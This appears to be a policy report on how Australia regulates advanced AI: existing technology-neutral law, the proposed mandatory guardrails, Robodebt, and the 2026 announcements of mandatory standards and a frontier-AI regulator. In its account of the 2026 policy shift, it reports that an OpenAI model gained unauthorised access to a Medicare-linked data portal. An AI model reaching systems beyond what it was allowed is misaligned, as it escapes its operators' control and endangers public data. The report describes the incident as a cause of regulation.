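# Regulating advanced AI used in Australia: existing law, the options for new law, and Australia's leverage

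## Who makes AI, who uses it in Australia, and how policy has changed since 2019

Australia imports most of the advanced artificial intelligence (AI) it uses. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable systems, and Australian banks, hospitals, government agencies and households use what those companies release. Courts and regulators can enforce the law against local organisations fairly easily, because these have staff, assets and licences in Australia. Enforcing it against the foreign companies that decided how a system would behave is harder, and for some purposes it is unclear whether Australian law applies to them at all.

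As of early December 2026, Australia has no general AI statute. From 2019 until the middle of 2026, the federal government relied on laws that predate the technology and on voluntary guidance. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards. In November, the government announced a safety regulator and duties for the companies that train the most capable models. It expects to introduce a bill in Parliament in early 2027 but has not yet published the text.

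### From developer to affected person

In an invented but typical example, a bank wants software that reads hardship applications (requests from borrowers who cannot meet their repayments) and recommends which ones to grant. The *developer* is a company in California that trained a large AI model and chose its training data, safety tests and terms of release. A cloud provider rents out the computers that run the model, perhaps in a data centre in Sydney. The bank is the *deployer*. It connects the model to customer records, writes the instructions and decides whether a staff member checks each recommendation. The borrower has a contract with the bank but not with the developer, and may not know that a model read the application.

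Suppose the system keeps rejecting loan applicants with irregular incomes. The fault could lie in the training, which the bank cannot inspect, or in the bank's instructions, which the developer never saw. Either way, applicants will complain to the bank, and an Australian regulator would probably start there too. Like the bank, most Australian organisations answer for what an AI system does but have limited control over the system itself.

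Some chains are shorter. A person in Perth who subscribes to a chatbot often gets the service directly from its developer. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, so its developer may have no part in how someone uses it and may not know about that use.

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese argued that a country that hung back would leave its workers and economy as "the last link of the digital supply chain". So (2026) reported in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks a safety regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the supply chain for frontier AI. Many Australian workers already use AI regularly. Research by the payroll company ADP, reported in Dynamic Business'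 *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, found that 44% use it several times a week, including 16% who use it nearly every day.

In this report, *deployment law* is law that applies because someone supplies or uses an AI system in a country, wherever the developer built it. The bank's duties to its borrower are deployment law, but a rule about a data centre's electricity is not, since it depends on where the building stands. *Technology-neutral law* regulates conduct or harm without naming the technology, so a ban on misleading customers covers a chatbot's false statement as well as a salesperson's. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The government's definition is about as loose. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to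 Operate* (2026), it means developers of the most technologically advanced models. That wording sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, by which a company could tell whether the rules apply to it.

### Who governs what

The Constitution gives the Commonwealth, or federal government, a list of powers that includes corporations, communications and overseas trade, and leaves most other matters to the six states. Federal statutes therefore contain much of the law that affects AI products, including privacy, online safety, financial services and copyright law. The states run planning approvals, public hospitals, schools and most policing, so they have a large say in where data centres go and how public services use AI. The two levels of government have already agreed on a joint framework for assurance of AI in government, which consists of guidelines rather than a statute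 (iTnews, *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework*). Independent regulators apply the federal statutes to particular companies. For example, the eSafety Commissioner handles online harms, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority supervises banks and insurers. The AI Safety Institute, which the Australian Government (2025) announced in November 2025, tests AI systems and advises these regulators but has no enforcement role.

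### Voluntary guidance, 2019 to early 2026

The federal government published its voluntary AI Ethics Principles in 2019. Nearly everything written specifically for AI over the next six years was also voluntary. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the approach throughout as existing technology-neutral laws plus voluntary guidance.

The government came close to leaving that path in September 2024, when it released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails, which would be legal duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) sets out the proposals paper's three legal routes: amending existing statutes one domain at a time, passing framework legislation, or enacting a new AI Act for the whole economy. In its final report of November 2024, a Senate committee backed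 the last and most ambitious route, calling for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI" (quoted in iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*).

None of this became law. Industry told the government that the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation, and in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended against them in an interim report. In October, new voluntary guidance replaced the 2024 standard. In December, after a consultation that drew more than 300 responses, the National AI Plan put the guardrails aside "at this time".

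The plan instead offered existing law with targeted fixes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, points to enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021, a review of AI regulation in healthcare and possible limits on "nudify" apps, which generate fake naked images of real people. The Business Council of Australia and the Productivity Commission welcomed the plan, but several experts did not. Dogan Kosterit quotes Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance, as saying, "Safety needs to lead, not follow."

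As late as the first half of 2026, there was little outward sign of a policy reversal. In March the government published non-binding expectations for large data centres. On 1 April, about sixteen months after the Senate committee's final report, it tabled its response, in which it compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity (Australian Government 2026).

### The turn to mandatory rules, July to November 2026

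In his speech of 15 July, Albanese promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He also created the Office of AI, effective that day, within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. His reason was that AI affected every minister's work, but the response until then had gone issue by issue and sector by sector. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the office has two tasks, to coordinate the design and passage of the new standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia".

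Law firms read the speech as a change of direction. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) said that it "reverses that trajectory", meaning the drift away from regulation under the National AI Plan. This is right about legal force, since voluntary expectations were to become binding rules, but less clear about subject matter. The detailed commitments concerned the power, water and location of data centres, and Australian artists' and journalists' control over the use of their work in training. The Prime Minister's media release, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, describes a framework "for large data centres and AI training". The invented bank, whose model was trained in California, would have found little in it that applied to hardship applications. Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *From Principles to Power Points*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz the day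 after the speech, listed the treatment of high-risk uses among the matters still undecided. They also could not say whether the Office of AI would coordinate, set standards or enforce them.

Five days later, on 20 July, six ministers issued a list that came closer to the bank's situation. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* has five items:

- a digital duty of care, which would put the onus on AI companies to build in safety by design (led by the Minister for Communications)
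- a second round of privacy reform (the Attorney-General)
- AI safety at work (the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations)
- consumer risks such as surveillance pricing by retailers and purchases by AI agents (the Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury)
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies (the Attorney-General)

The ministers commit to some measures in the release much more firmly than others. They say they will "legislate" the duty of care, but they are consulting on privacy and will "examine options" on consumer law. They will take up workplace issues through an existing forum of government, employers and unions. Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the "renewed energy around AI governance".

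On 26 August, National Cabinet, made up of the Prime Minister, premiers and chief ministers, backed the plan for national laws. It agreed to develop consistent mandatory standards for data centres' energy, water and land use, and said that Commonwealth legislation would complement state planning approvals and not duplicate them. Michael West Media's *PM backs down on renewables mandate for data centres* (2026) reported that the Commonwealth accepted a more flexible position after Queensland and the Northern Territory refused to require renewable power for new data centres. National Cabinet's communiqué contains no rules on model safety. It mentions "conditions associated with delivering AI training", but Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) found that phrase unclear in *Nine governments, one rulebook*.

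Model safety became part of the programme because of an accident. In September OpenAI told the government that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A bipartisan parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, responded in October with a letter of early advice to the Prime Minister. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

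On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and six duties for frontier developers, including incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. The duties would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, which makes them deployment law, unlike the July standards for data centres. According to So, they will go into the pending standards bill, beside the energy and copyright rules. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute. Two weeks after the announcement, the parliamentary committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations.

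### Law, announcements and recommendations

Despite many announcements in five months, legislation has changed little. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Standing |
| --- | --- |
| Privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination, online safety and company law | In force, and applies to AI mostly without naming it |
| Criminal offences for sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent | In force |
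| AI Ethics Principles, Guidance for AI Adoption, data centre expectations | Published, but voluntary |
| Australian Standards for AI | Announced; the government plans a bill for early 2027 |
| AI safety regulator and the six duties | Announced; no text and no penalty amounts |
| Digital duty of care | A ministerial priority for legislation |
| Mandatory reporting of AI incidents, as the Medicare review framed it | Recommended for consideration; the government has accepted the recommendation |
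| Experts inside AI companies, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment to creators for training data | Recommended by the parliamentary committee |

Two entries are easy to misread. Legislation is still needed to establish the regulator, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) makes clear, although some coverage, including So's, says the government "has established" it. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed the Medicare incident, but those on incident reporting and criminal law are only to consider or examine new rules, so accepting them does not commit it to making any. Incident reporting is also one of the six duties, however, so there the government has gone further than the review recommended.

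The timetable is also somewhat uncertain. The July announcement and National Cabinet both gave early 2027 as the date for the standards. But EconoTimes noted that on 10 November the government set no date for introducing the legislation on frontier companies, and said it would consult further before giving more detail.

### Four views of what the law should do

Much of the argument over that bill comes down to four positions, which can overlap.

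The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, says Australia should rely on existing statutes, fix gaps as they appear, and write AI-specific rules "only as a last resort". The 2024 Senate committee wanted a single law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy, so that duties would depend on how a system affects people. The November 2026 announcement reflects a third position, that the law should put safety and security duties on the developers of the most capable models, because deployers cannot see or fix what happens in training. The most demanding view is that a frontier model should need official approval before anyone deploys it in Australia.

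## The case for relying on existing laws

Until the middle of 2026, the government's position was to rely on existing laws. Supporters of this approach accept that AI causes harm but think Australian law already prohibits most of it, whatever tool the wrongdoer uses. They argue that regulators who know banking or medicine can therefore treat AI much as they treat any other new product, and that companies do not have to learn a second set of rules. The Productivity Commission set out the fullest version of this case in its interim report of August 2025 and its final report that December.

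The Commission's interim report was awkward for ministers because it asked the government to pause all work on the mandatory guardrails, according to the law firm Allens' briefing *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The government was then preparing to regulate AI, perhaps through a dedicated Act with bans on the riskiest uses, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*.

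By December the government had come to agree. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reasoned that existing regulators have the expertise, and that dealing with harms as they emerge lets the government adjust as it learns what AI can do. Agencies would monitor their own fields and report gaps in the law to the new AI Safety Institute. The department added that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms called for more regulation.

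The opposition had taken a similar position a year earlier. *Dissenting report*, by Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds, responded to the Senate committee's call for a high-risk AI law. It supported an AI Act only for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill, because the senators thought an Act would hurt productivity when it was barely growing. They relied on submissions from the Financial Services Council, the technology industry group DIGI and the Governance Institute of Australia. The Governance Institute's support is less certain, because by 2025 the Commission was listing it among the participants who disagreed with delaying mandatory rules.

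Amazon, National Australia Bank, Wesfarmers and the Business Council of Australia all favoured a delay, as the Commission records in *Harnessing data and digital technology*. But the Business Council had also called for an AI safety institute, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. In its response to the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Law Council of Australia also preferred targeted laws to a comprehensive Act, though the Commission noted that the Law Council had reservations about pausing the guardrails.

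### How the Commission's test works

The test starts from a particular use of AI, such as the hypothetical bank's system that keeps rejecting applicants with irregular incomes. A reviewer would first ask whether the system makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI. Loan officers misjudge such applicants too, so the reviewer would compare the system's decisions with those the bank's staff would have made. The reviewer would then ask whether the bank, the developer or both can influence the result.

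The next step is to check whether credit or anti-discrimination law already covers the rejections. If it does, better guidance or firmer enforcement may be enough. If it does not, the government should amend it or write a new rule that applies to lending decisions however the bank makes them. The Commission would allow an AI-specific rule only if those measures were not feasible or would leave too much risk. It calls this process a gap analysis and wants the agency that knows the field to carry it out.

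In *Harnessing data and digital technology* the Commission describes several kinds of gap. AI can make a once-rare harm common, as it did with fake sexual images. Parliament responded in 2024 by making it a crime to share real or fake sexual images without consent. Other laws are worded in ways that don't suit AI. Treasury's review of consumer law and the Therapeutic Goods Administration's review of medical products both found that the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending. For crimes such as fraud, which AI makes easier to commit, the Commission would first try more enforcement or higher penalties.

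The hardest gap is in liability. When a developer, a deployer and a user all contribute to an outcome, a court may struggle to decide who caused it, especially if nobody can explain the model's output. The Commission raises these problems but leaves them to later reviews, arguing that the right fix will vary from case to case.

Its preference for technology-neutral law has a practical basis. A law that banned only AI-based discrimination in hiring would not cover an employer who discriminated using a spreadsheet, and would give other employers a reason to avoid AI even where it did no worse than a person. The law would also become outdated quickly.

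The Commission accepts that there are exceptions to relying on technology-neutral law, and gives cars as an example. Importers cannot bring a model of car into Australia unless it meets the Australian Design Rules, because the government judged that technology-neutral law would not deal adequately with design defects. The Commission does not pursue the comparison with AI, but a frontier model is like a car in some respects. It usually arrives from overseas with its design settled, and the customer cannot repair it.

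The Commission judged that the mandatory guardrails failed the test. They covered every high-risk use without a prior assessment of how existing law dealt with each, and they would have treated any general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk. They also regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, which the Commission doubted would directly prevent harm. It approved of the same guardrails as voluntary guidance, and observed that larger organisations already follow similar practices. This suggests that making the guardrails mandatory would have changed little at big companies, but also that it would have cost them less than some of them feared.

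### What the A$116 billion measures

When the Commission announced the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology*, it said AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to the economy. Advocates of light regulation have cited the figure ever since.

The Commission based its estimate on one for the United States by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI will change by the productivity gain in that activity. The Commission kept his method but changed some of the inputs. The result is a gain in multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together.

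| Input or result | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Economic activity changed (first row × second) | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over a decade (third row × fourth) | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Most of the difference comes from the second row. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision at 2022 computing prices. The Commission pointed to falling prices and assumed that half of adoption would be systems that firms build themselves, which would be cost-effective for 50% of tasks. It assumed the other half would be ready-made products such as chatbots, which would be cost-effective for 90% of tasks, giving an average of 70%.

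The Commission kept Acemoglu's figure of a 21.5% saving in labour per task. It assumed that AI saves only labour in half of its uses. Labour receives 53% of Australian income, so the gain in those uses is 11.4%. In the other half, the Commission assumed that AI also saves capital, such as office space and equipment, so the full 21.5% counts. The average gain per task is therefore 16.4%.

Dividing the 2.3% by labour's share of income (0.53) gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. With population, employment and working hours at current levels, that comes to about A$116 billion, or A$4,400 per person, in 2023–24 prices. The Commission says the gain would come "over the next decade". The A$116 billion is better read as the increase in annual output once the gains have arrived than as a ten-year total, because it is 4.3% of about A$2.7 trillion, roughly one year's GDP.

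The Commission calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The published range for the gain in multifactor productivity runs from 0.5%, which would be worth about A$26 billion, to 13%. The estimate may well be too low, because most of the studies behind the task savings tested older models.

The Commission's A$116 billion estimate compares an economy that adopts AI with one that does not. It has no term for the effect of the law, so citing it as the cost of an AI Act is a misuse. The Commission says in its appendix that it has "not been able to directly estimate the impacts of privacy or AI reforms".

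In the formula, regulation would affect the gain through the adoption rate. If new rules cut adoption from 70% to 60%, the gain would fall by about A$17 billion, and it would rise by the same amount if rules made people trust AI more and lifted adoption to 80%. The Commission doesn't estimate either change, though the economic case for or against regulation depends largely on which is more likely.

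### Compliance costs and public trust

The Commission's evidence for a fall comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. One survey put the average cost of adapting to it above US$3 million for firms with at least 5,000 employees. Compared with American firms, European ones cut their data storage by 26%, and technology venture investment fell by 24%. Another study found that the law halved the number of new apps. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Commission cautions that most of this evidence is short-term, and that the law also affected many American firms, so comparisons with them would hide part of its effect.

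Europe's privacy law applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data. It is therefore a reasonable warning about an economy-wide AI law with duties for thousands of deployers, but much weaker evidence about a law for a few frontier developers. It is also not an AI law, and the Commission's chapter on AI gives no measured compliance cost for the EU's AI Act or any other AI statute.

The Commission also argues that firms put off investing when they expect new rules but don't know what those rules will be. The Australian Information Industry Association told it that unfinished lawmaking had produced a "wait-and-see" effect. But the accounting software company MYOB wanted to know where legal risk would sit in the supply chain, and Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but said that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". The government acknowledges in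 its own plan that firms are often unsure who is liable when they adopt AI. That uncertainty exists under current law, so leaving the law unchanged would not remove it.

Australia also has little foreign law to copy. The Commission calculated in December 2025 that places with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the OECD's GDP, places with narrow ones produced 16%, and places that had passed none produced the remaining 49%. The Commission would normally want Australia, as an importer of technology, to follow international rules, but there was no consensus on what those rules should be.

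The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in the plan that Australia cannot gain the economic benefits of AI if people do not trust it, though it cites no survey. The Commission thinks consistent regulation can build trust and make businesses more willing to invest. Both agree with advocates of new law that trust matters, but differ from them over whether enforcing existing law would be enough to earn it.

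The adoption figures in *Harnessing data and digital technology* do not clearly show that distrust keeps Australians from using AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 places Australia among the countries least optimistic about AI. Yet in an Ipsos survey for Google of just over 21,000 adults in 21 countries, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, about the same as the average of 48%. The United States is in the same group in the AI Index and receives by far the most AI investment. The regular use that ADP found among Australian workers is also consistent with people using a technology they are wary of.

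A Deloitte survey of 11,900 employees and students in 13 Asia-Pacific countries found lower AI use in Australia than the regional average. Adoption by businesses seems to depend heavily on their size. In early 2025, the National AI Centre found that 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, against 33% of those with four or fewer. Small firms may distrust AI more, but they also have less money and fewer specialists, and the Commission suspects that Australia's low rate of business investment explains part of the lag. None of these surveys tests whether a new law would persuade reluctant firms or customers to use AI. Following the same firms before and after a rule change would be a better test.

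### Slow reviews and general-purpose models

Critics object that reviewing the law one field at a time is slow and leaves nobody in charge of the models that every field relies on. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, told the Commission that existing laws need an overarching statute behind them, because opaque systems and long supply chains make those laws "extremely difficult" to apply. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney called for a "proactive regulatory response" and wanted a quick, high-level gap analysis to run alongside work on the guardrails (UTS, 2025).

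The Commission replied that officials had designed the guardrails before the reviews, so they could not say how the new duties would fit with existing ones, and companies might have had to do the same paperwork twice. It also argued that guardrails would solve some liability problems but not others. It responded to the criticism about delay by saying that agencies should finish their reviews urgently and start any they had not begun.

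Progress by then had been slow. The 2024–25 Budget had provided just under A$40 million over five years for work on safe AI, including clarifying existing laws. In December 2025 the Commission could name three completed reviews, by the health department, the Therapeutic Goods Administration and Treasury. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's review, which the Commission held up as a model for others, found the law "largely appropriate", but many of its findings called for more review or consultation before deciding what to change. Treasury's findings on consumer law still had to go to the states and territories, and the plan promised changes "when appropriate". This pace may be sensible for changing a definition in consumer law, but AI companies release new models much faster.

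The dissenting senators preferred to rely on existing laws, but they supplied some of the best evidence against doing so. McGrath and Reynolds attacked the government for inaction and quoted the industry department's admission, in January 2024, that "existing laws do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". Less than two years later, the same department made those laws the foundation of its plan. Much of the existing law provides a remedy after someone has suffered harm, which suits a wrongly refused loan better than a harm that is severe or hard to reverse.

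The Commission's reply is weakest on general-purpose models. Its test assigns each use of AI to the agency that knows the field, but a model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions belongs to no single field, and its developer makes the choices that make it safe or unsafe before any of those uses. The plan recognises this problem and distinguishes "upstream" risks, which arise from how a developer builds and trains a model, from "downstream" harms to people. Sector regulators have powers over many downstream harms, but the plan gave upstream risks to the AI Safety Institute, which has no power over developers.

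The Commission's test permits AI-specific law for this sort of gap, but the Commission never applied the test to it. It lists loss of control among the risks identified in the International AI Safety Report, but its worked examples concern matters such as deepfakes, fraud and the meaning of "manufacturer". Its conclusion that few AI risks are wholly new rests on cases of that kind.

### The change of course in 2026

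The mandatory standards that Albanese announced in July dealt mainly with data centres and AI training, so they contradicted the Commission's argument less than the word "mandatory" suggests. The larger departure from that argument came in November, with legal duties for the developers of a particular technology.

According to White, the November duties were the government's response to the Medicare incident. The existing-law approach was poorly suited to that incident because the agency that ran the portal was a victim, not a deployer, and the government learned of the breach from OpenAI. The review's recommendation on incident reporting suggests that the reviewers thought the current arrangements were insufficient.

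There were other cases too. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links the announcement to a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and to ministers' concern about public distrust. The government warned its own agencies in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* that frontier AI was an "anticipated step change in capability" that would make known security weaknesses more dangerous. Responding to harms as they emerge looks riskier if the next model could do much more damage than the last.

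The November duties appear to follow the Commission's test only in part. Its defenders can reasonably say that an incident exposed a gap, a review examined it, and the government then took the last step by proposing a narrow law to fill it. But the Commission would first have required a finding that technology-neutral law would fail, and Xinhua's account of the announcement mentions none. The government also published the review and announced the duties on the same day.

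For most uses of AI, the government still relies on existing laws. It has not revived the guardrails or proposed a single law for high-risk uses. In the July consumer safety priorities, it said it would "leverage and accelerate" existing work, which stays with the ministers already responsible for it. If the November duties become law as announced, they will apply to the company in California that trained the bank's model. The bank will still be accountable to its borrowers under the same credit, privacy and discrimination laws, with any amendments those ministers get through Parliament.

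## The case for one law covering high-risk uses

Fifteen months before the federal government made existing laws the foundation of its AI policy, it argued that those laws were not enough. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out the reasons, along with the mandatory guardrails. Parliaments wrote many of the relevant statutes on the assumption that people make the decisions. The duties in those statutes often fall on organisations that use AI rather than those that build it, and someone harmed by an opaque system may be unable to prove what went wrong. The department wanted developers and deployers to take precautions before a system reached the public, as the makers of medicines already must.

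Husic (2024), then industry minister, added an economic argument in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* that Australia needed more people to use AI, which depended on trust. The public had four weeks to respond. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) report in *Taking responsibility* that the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October.

### What counted as high risk

A system could be high-risk because of its use. An organisation would have had to consider possible harm to:

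- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, reputation or something of similar weight, such as access to housing or finance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

A sixth principle covered how severe and widespread the harm would be. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave borderline examples from the workplace. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Rostering software could be high-risk if it ignored employees' caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not be. The invented bank's hardship system would almost certainly have counted as high-risk, because it affects access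 to finance.

General-purpose models formed a separate category. The department defined these as models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. It reasoned that nobody can foresee all those purposes, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent. But the paper was inconsistent about which models it meant. In one place the category included only "advanced, highly-capable" models, and in another the government proposed to cover all general-purpose models, which would include small open-weight models that run on a laptop. The department also asked whether to set a threshold based on the computing used in training, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* sought clarity about the definition.

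### The ten guardrails applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a Melbourne software firm builds a hiring tool on a model trained by an American company, and a supermarket chain uses it to rank job applicants. The department's definition of a developer covered anyone who trains, adapts or combines models, so the American company and the software firm would both have had developers' duties. The supermarket chain would have been the deployer.

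| Guardrail | Developers (model company and software firm) | Deployer (supermarket) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible, how they train staff and how they will comply | Publish who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Risk management | Model company: manage bias, security flaws and foreseeable risks. Software firm: assess the risks of ranking applicants | Follow the instructions, manage risks specific to its own hiring and watch for new ones |
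| 3. Data | Check the quality, origin and legality of training data, and disclose its sources | Do the same for data it adds, such as records of past hires |
| 4. Testing | Test before release and monitor afterwards. The model company must also look for dangerous capabilities | Monitor the tool's results |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the tool so that a person can understand it and step in | Train recruiters to judge its rankings |
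| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell applicants that AI helps to decide |
| 7. Challenges | No specific duty | Set up a complaints process for applicants |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the system's abilities, limits and risks to those further down the chain | Report incidents and new risks to the developers |
| 9. Records | Document design, data, training and tests. The model company may also have to tell the government about large training runs | Keep records of how it used the tool |
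| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before anyone deploys the tool | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or a major change |

Suppose the tool marks down people with gaps in their work history, many of them mothers. Under discrimination law alone, one of those mothers would have to suspect why she was rejected and complain. With the guardrails, the software firm should find the pattern before selling the tool. If it doesn't, the supermarket might find it through monitoring. A rejected applicant would at least know that AI was involved and where to object.

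This kind of fault has already occurred. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of the 2024 Senate committee's report, describes an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to prefer men because men had written most of the CVs in its training data. Amazon scrapped the tool although no AI law required it to, but a supermarket using another company's tool is much less likely to find such a fault by itself.

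The weak point is the eighth guardrail, because both Australian firms depend on what the American company tells them, and the department accepted that developers could protect trade secrets. If the American company refused to share enough, the Australian firms would have duties they could not fully meet, and a regulator would find them easier to pursue than the company that caused the problem. The tenth guardrail could also be weak, because the department left open whether developers could assess themselves.

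### Three legal routes and the Senate committee's choice

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three ways to make the guardrails binding. The first was to write them into existing statutes one at a time. For the hiring tool, that would mean amending workplace or discrimination law. Businesses already know those laws, but each agency could define terms differently or give the work a low priority. Duties could apply before release only where a statute already allowed for that.

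The second option was framework legislation, an Act that defines high-risk AI and the guardrails but has no force until other Acts refer to it. This would make the definitions consistent, but enforcement would still depend on existing regulators and their current powers and penalties, which often do not extend to developers.

The third route, an AI Act for the whole economy, would bind developers and deployers directly. A new or existing regulator would enforce it, and sector laws would take precedence wherever they were at least as strict. The department warned that the Act could duplicate existing duties and would take time and money to set up. The department drew on a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

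In the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the committee rejected adapting existing laws because this would leave gaps between sectors. It saw merit in framework legislation but thought that only an Act covering the whole economy would stop some rights from falling "through the cracks", so it made such an Act its first recommendation. It accepted that the Act risked duplication, and noted that the big technology companies were prominent among those who preferred to adapt existing laws.

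The committee's second recommendation was to define high risk by principles and add a non-exhaustive list of examples, a combination that both the Law Council and the Tech Council supported. The third was to include general-purpose models on the list. Amazon, Meta and Google had frustrated the senators by avoiding questions about their training data, and the committee thought that any firm able to build such a model could afford to comply. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) also recommended that high risk clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work, a definition that would clearly have covered the hiring tool.

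### Robodebt and the argument for acting early

Robodebt is the best-known Australian example of what can happen when nobody properly checks an automated system before it starts. The scheme compared the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. When the figures did not match, it could spread the annual figure evenly across the year and treat any difference from the reported earnings as a sign of overpayment.

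A student might have earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then stopped working and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income came to A$500 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The student then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old.

In 2021, the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement over Robodebt and found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Commonwealth had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

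The law already prohibited what the government did, and people could appeal. The scheme still ran for years because each person saw only their own debt and many paid. Advocates of early action can fairly argue that remedies after the event give people little protection from a system that repeats one mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

Several guardrails address what went wrong. Annual income was unsuitable data for judging fortnightly entitlements (guardrail 3), and a trial on past cases with known fortnightly earnings would have exposed the error (guardrail 4). A person should have been able to stop a doubtful debt (guardrail 5). Recipients needed to know how the system had calculated the debt and to have a workable way to dispute it (guardrails 6 and 7). A compliance plan and an assessment before launch (guardrails 1 and 10) should have prompted a check on whether averaging was lawful.

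But the guardrails might not have applied to Robodebt. The department defined AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, whereas Robodebt's averaging was a fixed calculation. The committee pointed out in its chapter on automated decision-making that automated systems need not involve AI. The Royal Commission found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not fit social security law. Even if the guardrails had applied, a department that went ahead despite such advice could probably have passed its own conformity assessment. Robodebt is therefore a good argument for independent checks before launch, but those checks would need to cover all automated decisions, which an AI Act might not do.

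### Rules for government decisions

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and a body to monitor and audit the systems. The government agreed to consider the framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025.

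In April 2026 the Australian Government was still developing its framework for automated decision-making (ADM) in federal agencies. It promised safeguards, transparency requirements and technology-neutral drafting, so the framework should cover a future scheme like Robodebt whether or not it used AI. Ministers promised the framework again in July. Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the framework was meant to make decisions fair, accurate and transparent.

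From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and the personal information used to make them. This general notice will not give anyone the reasons for a particular decision.

Meanwhile, agencies have kept automating decisions. For most of a year, an automated tool determined older Australians' home-care funding, and staff could not override it even when they thought the result was wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes the independent MP Kate Chaney as saying that a partial fix came only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate. The fix applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

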